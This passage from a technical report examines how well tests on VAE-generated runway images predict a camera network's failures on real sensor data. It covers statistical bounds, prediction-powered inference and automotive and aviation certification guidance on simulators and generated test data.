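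Coverage and the failure rate both look better without night images, so the engineer would not have noticed the gap from either. The engineer could notice it from the filter, which rejects 60% of the night images instead of 5%, but the remaining 400 count as ordinary daytime tests. The filter could do much worse. Dola and colleagues point out that a VAE trained on CIFAR-10 can give higher densities to photographs of house numbers, which it was not trained on, than to CIFAR-10 images.

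The engineer can repeat the check with fog, low sun, wet tarmac and snow. If the filter raises an alarm for all five conditions, the engineer can be 95% confident that it has at least a 55% chance of raising one for another condition, since 0.55^5 is about 0.05. Even this bound assumes that the unknown conditions are like the known ones, and the engineer may well have thought of the most visible conditions first.

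To find the kinds of image that G draws too rarely, the engineer should encode images that were not used to train G or f, then apply the same method as for prior holes. With 2,000 images and 20 intervals per axis, each interval should hold about 100. Across all 160 intervals, counts below 65 or above 135 are unlikely to be chance, provided the images come from many different taxi runs. If the interval with the darkest images holds 260, such images are 2.6 times as common as in G's output, and the engineer should give that interval more weight. An almost empty interval may contain impossible images or rare ones, so someone has to decode a few images from it and look at them.

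The engineer can also use the fresh images to run a simple version of the reconstruction test by Bau and colleagues. The engineer encodes a night image, decodes it and compares the result with the original. If the runway's edge lights disappear, G can't draw them, even if its night images look plausible.

Finally, the engineer can train a second generator. Humayun and colleagues suggest training generators on several random subsets of the data and checking whether they learn the same set of images. This would reveal unstable training, but it would not reveal that a daytime dataset lacks night images, because every subset lacks them too. The second generator therefore needs different data, for example from an airport that operates around the clock.

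Suppose the engineer encodes 10,000 images from the second generator with the first one's encoder, and the filter rejects 1,500. If 70 of 100 inspected rejects show a plausible night runway and the other 30 are blurred, the first generator lacks night runway images that make up about a tenth of the second one's output. Running f on those images gives a first estimate of the failures that the shared data had hidden. But if both datasets come from the same flight simulator, the two generators will also share any errors in how the simulator renders night.

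## What results on generated inputs show about real sensor data

Even after the engineer has corrected every gap anyone can find in the generator, f's failure rate still describes only its performance on generated images. The aircraft's operator wants to know how f will do on images from the wing camera. Generated tests are good evidence for some claims about its performance there and very weak evidence for others.

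### Three claims and their premises

A tester might claim that f has a certain fault, that f is better than another network, or that f's failure rate is below some limit.

| Claim | What has to be true | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| f fails on this kind of image | The image is valid, the verdict is right, and f also fails on similar images from the camera | f reacted to a flaw in the drawing |
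| f fails less often than f′ | Moving to real data changes both failure rates by similar amounts, or by less than the gap between them | One network copes better with generated images than the other |
| f fails on fewer than 0.1% of images | Generated images come in real proportions, and f fails equally often on real and generated images of the same kind | The generator leaves out a condition, or draws it too cleanly |

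Dong and colleagues distinguish debug testing, which searches for faults, from assessment testing, which estimates reliability. They point out that the distribution-aware test generators available in 2021 all did debug testing. In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) review 235 studies of simulated driving tests and likewise conclude that finding failures, comparing versions and estimating risk need different evidence.

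A claimed fault is the easiest result to check on real data. If f misreads a generated runway with a low sun behind it, an engineer can photograph a real runway in the same light. If f misreads the photograph too, the fault is real regardless of the generator's quality. A failure rate can't be confirmed with a single check like this.

### How far apart the two failure rates can be

Let P be the real input distribution and Q the generated one, both taken over images together with their right answers. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any set of cases A:

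$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \max_A |P(A) - Q(A)|$$

The cases on which f fails are one such set, so the two failure rates can't differ by more than this distance:

$$|\theta_{real} - \theta_{gen}| \le \mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$$

With a generated failure rate of 0.1% and a distance of 0.05, the real failure rate can be anything from 0 to 5.1%. Rates near the upper end are realistic. If 5% of taxiing happens at night, the generator produces only daytime images, and f fails on every night image, the real rate is 0.95 × 0.1% + 5%, or just under 5.1%.

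Running more generated tests barely lowers the failure rate the engineer can claim for real data. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the engineer can claim a failure rate below 0.1% on generated inputs and below 5.1% on real ones. Three million tests without a failure would lower the 5.1% only to just over 5%, because the distance of 0.05 between the generated and real distributions adds 5 percentage points however many tests are run. To claim a real failure rate below 0.1% from this bound, the engineer would need a distance below 0.001.

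The bound is even less useful for comparing networks. If f fails on 0.5% of generated images and f′ on 0.8%, a distance of 0.05 allows failure rates on real data of up to 5.5% and 5.8%, so either network could be better.

### Why samples can't certify the distance

Suppose a generator stores 10^12 real photographs and returns one at random. Among 10,000 draws, the chance of any repeat is about 0.00005, so no statistical test could reliably tell its output from 10,000 fresh photographs. But the store lacks nearly every picture the camera will ever take, so the distance between the generator's distribution and the camera's is close to 1. Any test that certified a small distance for a perfect generator would also wrongly certify one for this generator.

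Samples can show that the total variation distance between real and generated images is large. If a classifier trained on equal numbers of real and generated images tells new ones apart with accuracy a, the distance is at least 2a − 1, so 52.5% accuracy means a distance of at least 0.05. But 50% accuracy doesn't mean the distance is zero, because a better classifier might tell them apart. Comparing how many real and generated images fall in each latent interval has the same limitation, since grouping images can only hide differences. A VAE's training loss doesn't help either, because converting it to a distance requires the entropy of real images, which is unknown.

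For the runway VAE, the true distance is practically 1. Its decoder maps eight latent dimensions to 512 pixel values and adds no noise, so its images lie on an eight-dimensional surface in pixel space. A noisy camera image almost never lies on that surface. With a distance this close to 1, the bound allows any failure rate from 0 to 100%.

The bound is pessimistic because it covers every possible network, including one that fails exactly where P and Q differ. On images from the generator with the stored photographs, f's failure rate would almost certainly be close to its failure rate on real data. To get a useful bound, the tester has to assume something about f, for example that its failures depend mainly on properties that the latent regions capture.

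### Wrong proportions and different behaviour

The regions make it possible to split the error into two parts. As in the stratified estimate, region i has probability w_i and failure rate θ_i on generated images. Let r_i be its share of real images and ρ_i f's failure rate on them. Then:

$$\theta_{real} - \theta_{gen} = \sum_i (r_i - w_i)\,\theta_i + \sum_i r_i\,(\rho_i - \theta_i)$$

The left-hand sum is the error from wrong proportions, and the right-hand sum is the error from f behaving differently on real and generated images in the same region. An invented example with three runway conditions shows both errors.

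| Condition | Generated share | Real share | Failures on generated images | Failures on real images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 80% | 60% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Cloud | 19% | 30% | 1% | 1.5% |
| Low sun | 1% | 10% | 5% | 8% |
| Overall | | | 0.40% | 1.49% |

Replacing the generated shares with the real ones raises the estimate from 0.40% to 0.92%. The remaining 0.57-point gap comes from different behaviour.

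The engineer can correct the proportions without labels by encoding camera images from many separate taxi runs and using each region's share of them as its weight in the stratified estimate. The encoder was trained on simulated images, so the engineer also has to check that it puts real ones in the right regions. Images that the filter rejects need their own row, which has no failure rate from generated images.

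Unlabelled images can't reveal the second part of the error. Suppose a mechanic mounts the camera 2 degrees off. Every image still looks like a normal runway seen at a slightly different heading and encodes without trouble, but f's heading estimates are all wrong by 2 degrees. The engineer can find this error only by comparing the estimates with a heading measured some other way.

Those measurements have errors too. For *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection* (2025), Chigot, Wilson and colleagues labelled Airbus's real landing images automatically from the GPS positions of the aircraft and runway. They warn that miscalibration and cloud can make these labels wrong. Labelling enough images of the conditions that matter most is also expensive. With 300 labelled images of low sun, the engineer could only just tell a failure rate of 8% from one of 5%.

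### Correcting many machine verdicts with a few real labels

Prediction-powered inference is a way to make labelled data go further. The engineer has L real images with a true verdict y (1 if f fails, 0 if not) and U more real images without one. A cheap automatic judge gives a verdict g on all of them. In the runway example, the judge could be a second network, with g = 1 whenever its heading differs from f's by more than 2 degrees. The estimate is:

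$$\hat\theta = \frac{\lambda}{U}\sum_{j=1}^{U} g(\tilde x_j) + \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\big(y_i - \lambda\, g(x_i)\big)$$

The left-hand term is the failure rate on the large sample, according to the judge. The right-hand term corrects for the judge's error, as measured on the small sample. The weight λ sets how much the judge's results count in the estimate. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate is right on average for any fixed λ, even if the judge is biased, and that a well-chosen λ never makes it less precise than an estimate from the labels alone.

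Suppose the engineer has 20,000 unlabelled images and 1,000 labelled ones. The judge flags failures on 6.0% of the unlabelled images. Among the labelled images, f actually fails on 40 (4.0%), and the judge flags 55 (5.5%), 35 of them correctly. With λ = 1, the estimated failure rate is 6.0% + 4.0% − 5.5% = 4.5%.

| λ | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (labels only) | 4.0% | 2.8% to 5.2% |
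| 0.6 | 4.3% | 3.5% to 5.1% |
| 1 | 4.5% | 3.5% to 5.5% |

With λ = 0.6, the 1,000 labels give an estimate as precise as about 2,050 labels would give without the judge. This agrees with a rule of thumb in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) that a judge explaining half of the variation in the true results roughly halves the number of labels needed.

The intervals assume that the judge makes a fair number of errors on the labelled sample. If it makes none on 1,000 labelled images, the formula breaks down, as the stratified formula does when there are no failures, and the judge could still miss failures on up to about 0.3% of images.

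### Which methods accept generated inputs

Prediction-powered inference can't be used with generated inputs. Both samples must come from the same distribution, as *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) states, so the large sample must be real images labelled by a machine. If the engineer used generated images instead, and the judge reported failures on 1.0% of them, the estimate with λ = 1 would be 1.0% + 4.0% − 5.5%, a failure rate of −0.5%. *PERRY* (2025), a paper on evaluating decision policies, makes the same distinction and argues that generating both the cases and their outcomes requires a different method.

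Simply pooling real and generated data is worse. Suppose f fails on 8 of 200 real images and on 200 of 20,000 generated ones. The pooled failure rate is 1.03%, with an interval of about 0.9% to 1.2%, although the rate on the real images alone is 4%. *Learning a Size-Weight Frontier for Synthetic-Augmented Inference* (2026) warns of narrow intervals like this that miss the true value. It aims to find how many synthetic samples a tester can add, for each weight given to them, before the interval stops being valid.

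Three other approaches do take generated cases, each at a price.

| Method | Large sample | Small sample | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction-powered inference | Real images with machine verdicts | Real images with true verdicts | Both samples have the same distribution |
| Control variates | Simulated cases | Real cases, each with a simulated copy | The extra simulated cases have the same mix as the copies |
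| Limited pooling | Generated cases with outcomes | Real cases with outcomes | The number and weight of generated cases stay below a safe limit |
| Exchangeable tasks | Generated cases for the new task | Earlier tasks with both kinds of result | The new task resembles the earlier ones |

Control variates use the same formula as prediction-powered inference, with the simulated result serving as the prediction. *Sim2Val* (2025) applied them to a self-driving system by replaying real drives in a simulator reconstructed from sensor data. For the closest distance to another vehicle at intersections, 138 drives with both real and simulated results, plus 781 with only simulated results, gave a confidence interval as narrow as 807 real drives would have. The correlation between simulated and real results was above 0.9. Distances vary smoothly, and a correlation that high is much less likely for rare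 failures.

In the runway example, the engineer could encode and decode each labelled photograph, then run f on both the original and the reconstruction. The extra generated images would then have to match the real mix of conditions, so drawing them from the prior would bring back the error from wrong proportions.

*Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (2026) instead uses other tasks to estimate the gap between real and synthetic results. In a simple version of this idea, the engineer has measured the failure rates of 19 earlier networks on both real and generated data. The gap for each network is its real rate minus its generated rate. If the new network is like a random addition to that group, the chance that its gap is the largest of the 20 is 5%. Its generated rate plus the largest earlier gap is then a 95% upper bound on its real rate. This method depends on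 the new network being similar to the earlier ones, and 19 networks tested at one airport are weak evidence about a network at another.

### Matching rates can hide different failures

Failure rates, rankings and individual failures can each carry over from generated inputs to real data without the others. The clearest way to measure this is to test the network on generated and real versions of the same situations and sort the results, as in this invented example with 1,000 pairs.

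| | Passes on the real image | Fails on the real image |
|---|---|---|
| Passes on the generated image | 940 | 30 |
| Fails on the generated image | 20 | 10 |

The failure rates are close, at 3% on generated images and 4% on real ones. But only 10 of the 30 failures on generated images also occur on real ones, so the generated tests miss 30 of the 40 real failures. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues call for benchmarks that publish the full table of passes and failures in both settings. They distinguish false confidence, where a test passes in simulation but fails in reality, from false alarms, where it fails in simulation but passes in reality. Of the 235 studies they reviewed, 132 compared simulation with reality directly. Only 61 measured at least two of four things (sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes), so it is often unclear whether a difference in the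 images changed any test result.

### What carried over in driving

The most direct evidence comes from a small camera-equipped car and its digital copy. In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) tested two driving systems on matching indoor courses. The end-to-end system is a single network that steers directly from camera images. The modular system finds obstacles with a depth sensor and plans a path around them. Each system drove in four settings: reality, full simulation, a real car fed simulated sensor data, and mixed reality, where the simulator draws selected objects into the real sensor data. The table gives the number of failed runs.

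| System and course | Real | Full simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, obstacle on a bend | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, obstacle on a bend | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| End-to-end, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not run | 3 of 3 |
| Modular, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not run | 0 of 3 |

No system failed on an easier course in any setting. On the bend, the modular system did best in simulation, but the end-to-end system did best in the real runs. The real difference was 0 failures in 5 runs against 4 in 8, which would arise by chance about one time in ten, but the simulated ranking was clearly no help. For the end-to-end system, simulation predicted failures on the bend that didn't happen in the real runs and missed real failures in the unfamiliar room, so no fixed safety margin would have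 corrected both errors.

When the researchers gave the modular system the true obstacle positions, it passed all eight runs in both settings, so the gap came from perception, which is the part that generated images are meant to test. Mixed reality reproduced the number of failures in every row. The runway engineer could use the same approach by drawing skid marks or puddles into real photographs, which keeps the camera noise and background.

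Average scores have changed less between real and simulated images. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (2026) trained lane detectors on real or simulated images and tested them on both. The F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false lanes, fell by 2 to 5% when the training and test images were of different kinds. That is a small change in average quality, but a shift of two percentage points is 20 times the 0.1% limit that the engineer might want to claim.

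Other studies differ on whether generated images understate or overstate a network's performance on real ones. In *Rethinking Driving World Model as Synthetic Data Generator for Perception Tasks* (2025), a pretrained detector reached 82% of its usual performance on a fully generated copy of a driving dataset's validation set. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) found the opposite for classifiers trained on images from text-to-image models. The classifier trained on images from Flux-dev scored 95.5% on new images from the same model and 19.3% on real photographs. Among 13 such classifiers, the one with the best score on generated images (99.2%) had the second-worst score on real ones (10.3%).

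A plausible explanation is that networks do better on the kind of image they were trained on. The small car's results fit this only partly, because its end-to-end network was trained on real images and failed in simulation on the bend, but did better in simulation in the unfamiliar room. For the runway, f and G were both trained on data from the same simulator, so the generated failure rate is more likely to be too low than too high.

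Evidence on rankings outside driving is also mixed. *Do Vision-Language Models See Urban Scenes as People Do?* (2025) compared 50 synthetic street scenes with 50 real photographs. The models agreed slightly less with people on the synthetic scenes, but their ranking stayed the same. *What's in Common?* (2025) also found synthetic images harder, but the gap was smaller for weaker models. Such differences between models can reverse a close ranking.

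### What is known about runways

Aviation studies have mostly looked at landing, where a network has to find the runway in the image. In *LARD 2.0*, Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026) rendered the same approaches to 260 airports from five sources: two flight simulators and three collections of satellite imagery. They trained eleven detectors on different combinations of sources. The one trained only on images from the X-Plane simulator did well on those images but poorly on images from every other source. Detectors trained on several sources generalised much better.

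That comparison included no real photographs, so it doesn't measure the gap to reality. But it should worry the runway engineer, whose images all come from X-Plane. A detector that does well in one simulator and fails in four other renderings of the same approaches may have learned that simulator's textures. The engineer can run the same check on f by rendering a few hundred taxi positions in a second simulator, which also supplies the correct headings. The labels need care because the sources place the same runway corner a few metres apart, and Bougacha and colleagues had to calibrate each source separately.

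The earlier version of their dataset does include real landing images. A runway detector called YOLO-RWY had an average precision of 0.760 on its synthetic images, 0.611 on ordinary real ones and 0.413 on difficult real ones. The synthetic score alone would have overstated the detector's performance on real images, especially the difficult ones.

Chigot and colleagues found that a detector trained on 1,000 real daytime images had an average precision of 15.2 (out of 100) on real night images. One trained on simulated day and night images reached 43.2, although it had seen no real night runways in training, apart from any in its general pretraining data. Simulated darkness was therefore similar enough to real darkness for the network to learn something useful from it. However, they tested only on real images, so their results don't show how well tests on synthetic images predict results on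 real ones.

### How much to trust generated results

The best reason to hope that results on generated images carry over to real sensor data is that the images don't need to look real. Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022), in *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling*, argue that a simulation can be trusted if the simulated perception system makes the same errors as the real one in the same situations. In the two-part formula, that means ρ_i = θ_i in every region. To apply this idea, they ran an obstacle detector on real traffic photographs, recorded which of 37,498 obstacles it found, and trained a small model to predict detection from 14 properties such as distance and occlusion. The small model then replaced the detector in a braking simulation, which therefore needed no images.

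The runway engineer could do the same with position, heading and weather, using f's measured errors on real images. The weakness is that the list of properties may leave out something that affects those errors. Innes and Ramamoorthy concede that weather, time of day and reflections affect detection but were not in their data, and that their model can't represent false detections. Their estimated crash probability of 5 × 10^−15 therefore applies only to the model, since nobody compared it with real crashes.

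The strongest reason for pessimism is that validating generated tests for a very low failure rate takes about as many labelled real images as measuring the rate directly. To show that generated passes hide real failures on fewer than 0.1% of images, the engineer needs about 3,000 independent labelled real images without one such case. But passing on 3,000 real images already bounds f's failure rate at 0.1%, without a generator. Prediction-powered inference and control variates save labels when failures are fairly common, as in the 4% example, but save little when they are rare.

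Generated tests are therefore most useful before the real data arrive. If f fails often on generated images with low sun, the engineer can schedule taxi runs at dawn and spend the labelling budget on those photographs. Failures that recur in them are confirmed faults. Generated results are reasonable evidence for choosing between two versions of f if the gap between them is large, neither was trained on G's images, and their order is the same in a second simulator. A claim about the failure rate in service requires labelled images from the camera.

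## How automotive and aviation guidance treats generated test data

An assessor, such as a certification authority, uses published rules to decide whether the engineer's evidence about f is good enough. None of the main texts for road vehicles or aircraft has provisions for latent test classes, but some regulate simulators and others regulate the data that a network learns from. Both kinds apply to the generator, because it is a simulator trained on data.

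### Road vehicles: rules for simulators

The binding European rules on simulated tests are in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which is in force in every member state and covers the approval of automated driving systems for fully automated vehicles. It sets out principles for judging the credibility of a "virtual toolchain", the simulation programs a manufacturer uses to validate the system. Credibility covers what the simulation can do, how accurately it reproduces measurements, how sound its data and algorithms are, how competently people use it, and whether it suits the purpose.

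These principles don't apply to aircraft, but they are the most detailed binding rules on simulators, so they are a useful test of the runway generator. An assessor applying them to G would look for the following.

- *Pedigree of the data.* The engineer documents the data behind the simulation and how much of the intended function they cover. For G, the record would show images from one simulated runway and one aircraft.
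- *Verification.* The engineer shows that the programs compute what they should, and how sensitive the output is to each input. G's inputs are its latent coordinates, so the stretch σ is one possible measure of sensitivity.
- *Validation.* The engineer chooses measures of agreement with the real world, sets the required accuracy, and states the range of conditions over which the comparison holds.
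- *Uncertainty.* The engineer estimates how errors in the data and in the model carry over to the test results.

The principles suit simulators that engineers build from physical laws. Engineers can measure a tyre model's friction coefficient on a track, but no single weight in a VAE corresponds to anything measurable, so they can validate only the images it generates. The regulation has no provisions specific to learned image generators but doesn't exclude them, so a VAE would have to meet the same principles as any other simulator.

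In an amendment of 3 March 2026, the European Commission (2026) reworded the rules on a manufacturer's safety management. The manufacturer now has to make arrangements with any organisation involved in developing, manufacturing or deploying the driving system, including contracted suppliers and service providers. It is unclear whether this includes a company that only sells an image generator for testing, but a manufacturer that relies on one would be wise to assume it does.

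In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). There are two texts because countries belong to two different treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle rules. It is not yet in force because its treaty gives governments six months to object to a new regulation. The other text, a Global Technical Regulation, takes effect only through each country's own rulemaking, as the law firm Sidley (2026) explains.

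The Global Technical Regulation requires a safety management system, a documented safety case, monitoring after deployment, and testing in simulation, on a track and on real roads (summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*, 2026). The test methods, including simulation, have to be credible. A generated suite could therefore support a safety case under these rules but could never replace the track and road tests. The published summaries cover virtual testing in general, with no separate rules for learned generators. In May 2026 the drafting group also circulated guidance that adds explanations and examples to the two texts without creating new obligations. That guidance would be a natural place for advice on learned generators, because adding it there would not require amending the regulations.

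### Road vehicles: the ISO standards

The ISO standards are voluntary unless a contract or a regulator adopts them. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that occur without a malfunction, such as a camera network misreading the road in glare. It sorts driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. The developer has to show that the hazardous ones, including those nobody has identified, pose an acceptably small risk. A latent search can help by finding unknown hazardous scenarios, but only those that G can generate.

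ISO/TS 5083, published in 2025, gives guidance on designing and validating a whole automated driving system. It has no procedure for showing that a learned image generator is fit for testing.

The closest guidance is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can publish faster than a full standard. It describes properties of AI systems that a developer can use to argue that no unreasonable risk remains, and it has a separate clause on data. But its scope excludes specific guidelines for software tools that use AI methods, such as a VAE that generates test images. A car maker can therefore apply the data clause to the generated images once they are in a test set, but needs other guidance for the VAE itself.

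### Aviation: rules for data

Aviation authorities have developed more guidance on data than on simulators, although hardly any of it is binding yet. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published Issue 2 of its concept paper on machine learning in 2024. It covers Level 1 systems, which assist people, and Level 2 systems, which work with people as a team. One of its use cases is a camera-based landing system, so it is the most relevant text for the runway camera.

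EASA's guidance distinguishes between the completeness and the representativeness of a dataset. Data are complete if they sufficiently cover the operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which the system is meant to work. They are representative if their main characteristics are distributed as they will be in service. If 10% of taxiing happens at night, a dataset with 1% night images may be complete but is not representative, and a dataset with no night images is neither complete nor representative. The applicant sets requirements for both properties, checks the data against them, and divides the data into training, validation and test sets. The test set has to be independent of the other two.

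Latent-space coverage and interval counts measure a dataset against the generative model G, whereas EASA defines both properties relative to the operating conditions. A dataset of only daytime images can therefore score well if G was trained without night images.

The two properties also conflict, because a test suite with one test in every region over-represents rare conditions. The engineer can keep a separate suite for each property or reweight the results.

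### Aviation: what is still in draft

In November 2025 EASA proposed its first rules on AI, NPA 2025-07, which set out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. By September 2026 the comment period had closed and EASA had not yet published its responses, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* (2025) describes the first proposal as covering supervised and unsupervised learning and leaving generative AI for later. That postponement concerns generative systems that take part in aviation activities, and it doesn't settle what an applicant has to show about a generator used only to produce test images on the ground.

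In slides from November 2025, EASA listed the objectives of its concept paper alongside the AI Act's requirements for data. One requirement is to examine data for biases that could affect safety, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs. This applies to the runway network because its estimates steer the aircraft and so affect what the camera records next. If the training data contain mostly small offsets, f is least reliable when its own errors have taken the aircraft far from the centreline. An engineer could address this requirement with generated images of large offsets, provided the generator has learned to produce them.

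The proposed Issue 3 of EASA's concept paper, open for comment until 12 August 2026, extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3, or "advanced automation" (EASA, 2026). At Level 3 the human user may be somewhere else or absent. A network that shows a pilot the estimated offset would be Level 1, while an aircraft that taxied with nobody on board would be Level 3.

The aviation industry's standard for machine learning is late. SAE International and EUROCAE, two standards bodies, have worked on AI in aviation through a joint committee since 2019. Their main document, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, will give guidelines for developing and assuring aircraft systems that contain machine learning. Their slides for a meeting with the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the target for publication.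 That month, an annual report by EUROCAE (2026) still listed ED-324 as under development, and there is no sign that it has been published since. EUROCAE opened a draft for comment in August 2025, but an applicant who relies on it risks having to redo the work. The EUROCAE working group had also planned a supporting report for June 2027, so explanations and examples may take even longer.

The MLEAP project looked for ways to meet such requirements. Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis ran it for EASA, and its final report came out in 2024. One of the project's three tasks dealt with the completeness and representativeness of data and with corner cases. According to EASA's *MLEAP final deliverable*, that task produced a selection grid of methods for checking whether a dataset represents its target domain. The grid can help an engineer justify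 a choice of method, but it is a research result and is not binding.

The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance is a plan of work and sets no requirements for generated data or the tools that make them. Its principles include starting with lower-risk uses and treating systems that stop learning before they enter service separately from those that continue. The runway network stops learning before service, so it is in the easier group. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report on research that ended in September 2024, still described uncertainty about how to certify machine learning with confidence.

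### Qualifying the generator as a tool

Both industries have older rules for the software tools used in development. In cars, the functional safety standard ISO 26262 rates a tool on whether a fault in it could put an error into the product or let one go undetected, and on how likely the rest of the process is to notice the fault. A tool that could miss an error that nothing else would catch needs the most evidence that it works correctly.

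Aircraft software follows DO-178C and its companion on tools, DO-330. Engineers have to qualify a tool if it replaces or automates a required step and nobody verifies its output. The amount of evidence required depends on how they use the tool, and the runway generator could fall into any of three levels.

| Use of the generator | What an error in G could do | Demand |
|---|---|---|
| Extra tests on top of a full programme of taxi trials | Fail to reveal a fault in f | Lowest |
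| Generated dusk images replace some trials at dusk | Hide a fault that a trial would have found | Higher |
| G also produces training images for f | Put a fault into f | Arguably the highest |

An engineer who wants to keep the demands low should therefore not use the same generator for training and testing, even though one VAE could easily do both.

Qualification starts with written requirements for the tool. For a VAE that takes heading and offset as inputs, one requirement could be that at least 99% of images show the requested heading to within 0.5 degrees. The engineer can check this by fitting a line to the centreline in each of a random sample of images. If all 300 images in a sample pass, the requirement is met with 95% confidence. If one image fails, the same confidence requires a sample of about 475. The line-fitting program is also a tool, but it is small and conventional, and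 the engineer can test it on simulator images whose heading is known.

The alternative is to verify the output instead of the tool. One person could inspect all 13,504 runway tests in about a day and remove the impossible images, which is probably much less work than qualifying a neural network. However, inspection can't reveal images that G failed to generate.

Qualification can detect this gap only if the tool's requirements list the conditions that G must produce, such as a wet runway, low sun and a worn centreline. The engineer can then request each one and check the results. Anything missing from the list remains unchecked, so the list should come from people who know the airport and not from the training data.

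### Where the texts agree and differ

| Text | Status in October 2026 | What applies to a generated test suite |
|---|---|---|
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | In force and binding, amended in March 2026 | Credibility principles for any simulator |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Adopted, not yet in force | Credible virtual tests beside track and road tests |
| UN Global Technical Regulation | Adopted, needs national rules | The same |
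| ISO 21448 and ISO/TS 5083 | Published, voluntary | General guidance on validation |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published, voluntary | A clause on data, no specific guidance on AI-based tools |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 2 | Published guidance | Completeness, representativeness, independent test set |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 3 | Proposed | Extends the guidance to Level 3 |
| EASA's NPA 2025-07 | Proposed, responses to comments pending | Data requirements, with generative AI left for later |
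| ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft | Nothing final |
| MLEAP report | Published research | A grid of methods for checking data |
| FAA roadmap | Published plan | No specific requirements |

Automotive and aviation developers have to describe the operating conditions before they judge any data, and they have to document where the data came from. Neither industry has set a minimum coverage percentage or fidelity score for generated test suites. The applicant proposes and defends a threshold, which is difficult when coverage depends on the particular VAE and the number of intervals.

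Automotive and aviation guidance differ mainly in what the applicant has to prove. Car makers have to show that their simulator agrees with the real world, so an assessor would first look at how closely G's images match the camera's. Aviation applicants have to show that the data match the operating conditions and that the test set is independent. A VAE trained on the same images as f fails the independence requirement, however realistic its output, because its samples all derive from f's training data.

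An engineer can meet the requirement by dividing the recordings four ways. With 100 taxi runs, 50 could go to training f, 10 to choosing its settings, 20 to training G and 20 to a final test set kept unused until the end. G would then learn from far fewer images and might generate worse ones. If the engineer retrains f after seeing it fail on generated images, information from G's 20 runs has reached f, and only the last 20 remain independent. An option that needs fewer recordings is to train G on f's own training runs and present the generated tests as a development aid, not as independent evidence.

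### What an assessor could ask for

Put together, these texts suggest a list of evidence for the runway camera. The last two columns give what today's methods can supply.

| Evidence | Available? | How, or why not |
|---|---|---|
| A list of operating conditions | Yes | Engineers and airport staff write it |
| Records of the data, settings and versions behind f and G | Yes | Ordinary record-keeping |
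| Final test images that neither f nor G has learned from | Yes | Set aside whole taxi runs |
| Proof that images show the requested heading | Yes | Measure the centreline in a sample |
| The share of generated images that are valid | Yes | People inspect a random sample |
| Coverage of latent combinations | Yes | Easy to compute, but no agreed target |
| A bound on the failure rate for generated images | Yes | Independent draws from the prior |
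| A test for every listed condition | Partly | Only for conditions that the engineer can request from G |
| A match between generated and camera images in each condition | Partly | Fidelity scores rank generators but have no absolute pass mark |
| A correct verdict on every test | Partly | Every oracle makes some errors |
| Proof that the aircraft stays within 1.5 metres of the centreline | Partly | Simulated taxi runs depend on G matching the camera |
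| Results that remain valid after an update | Partly | Retraining G changes the regions |
| Proof that G leaves out no relevant condition | No | Checks only cover conditions that someone thought of |
| A bound on the failure rate in service | No | Needs labelled camera images |

Most of the items marked "yes" concern the generated images and the record-keeping. The two marked "no" concern the world outside the generator, and they matter most to an assessor deciding whether the aircraft may taxi. The other items are still useful because a safety case usually combines several kinds of evidence, and a generated suite can cover combinations of position, heading and cloud that a few dozen taxi runs would never reach.

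Coverage is the item an engineer is most likely to overstate. If the safety case states that the suite "covers 100% of the input space", an assessor could ask what the 448,000 combinations refer to, and the answer would be intervals on eight unnamed axes of one particular VAE. A better statement would be that the suite includes at least 200 images for each listed combination of offset, heading and cloud, and systematically varies the remaining latent axes within each combination. The assessor can compare the first part with the list of operating conditions, and the second part supports the claim that the tests in each class are not near-copies of one another. Tests traced to written requirements, as in RBT4DNN, fit the same format.

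The engineer should set the pass mark for the match between generated and camera images before looking at the results, as the European principles for simulators imply. One workable rule uses f itself instead of fidelity scores. The engineer takes labelled camera images in each condition, generates images with the same heading and offset, and compares f's average heading error on the two sets. The rule might accept G for a condition only if the average errors differ by less than 0.3 degrees. If the individual errors have a standard deviation of 1.5 degrees, 400 images in each set give a standard error of about 0.11 degrees for the difference, or a 95% margin of about 0.2 degrees. This is precise enough to confirm a small difference and to detect a difference of half a degree. A condition without camera images can't pass this rule, and the safety case should list it as not tested against camera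 images.

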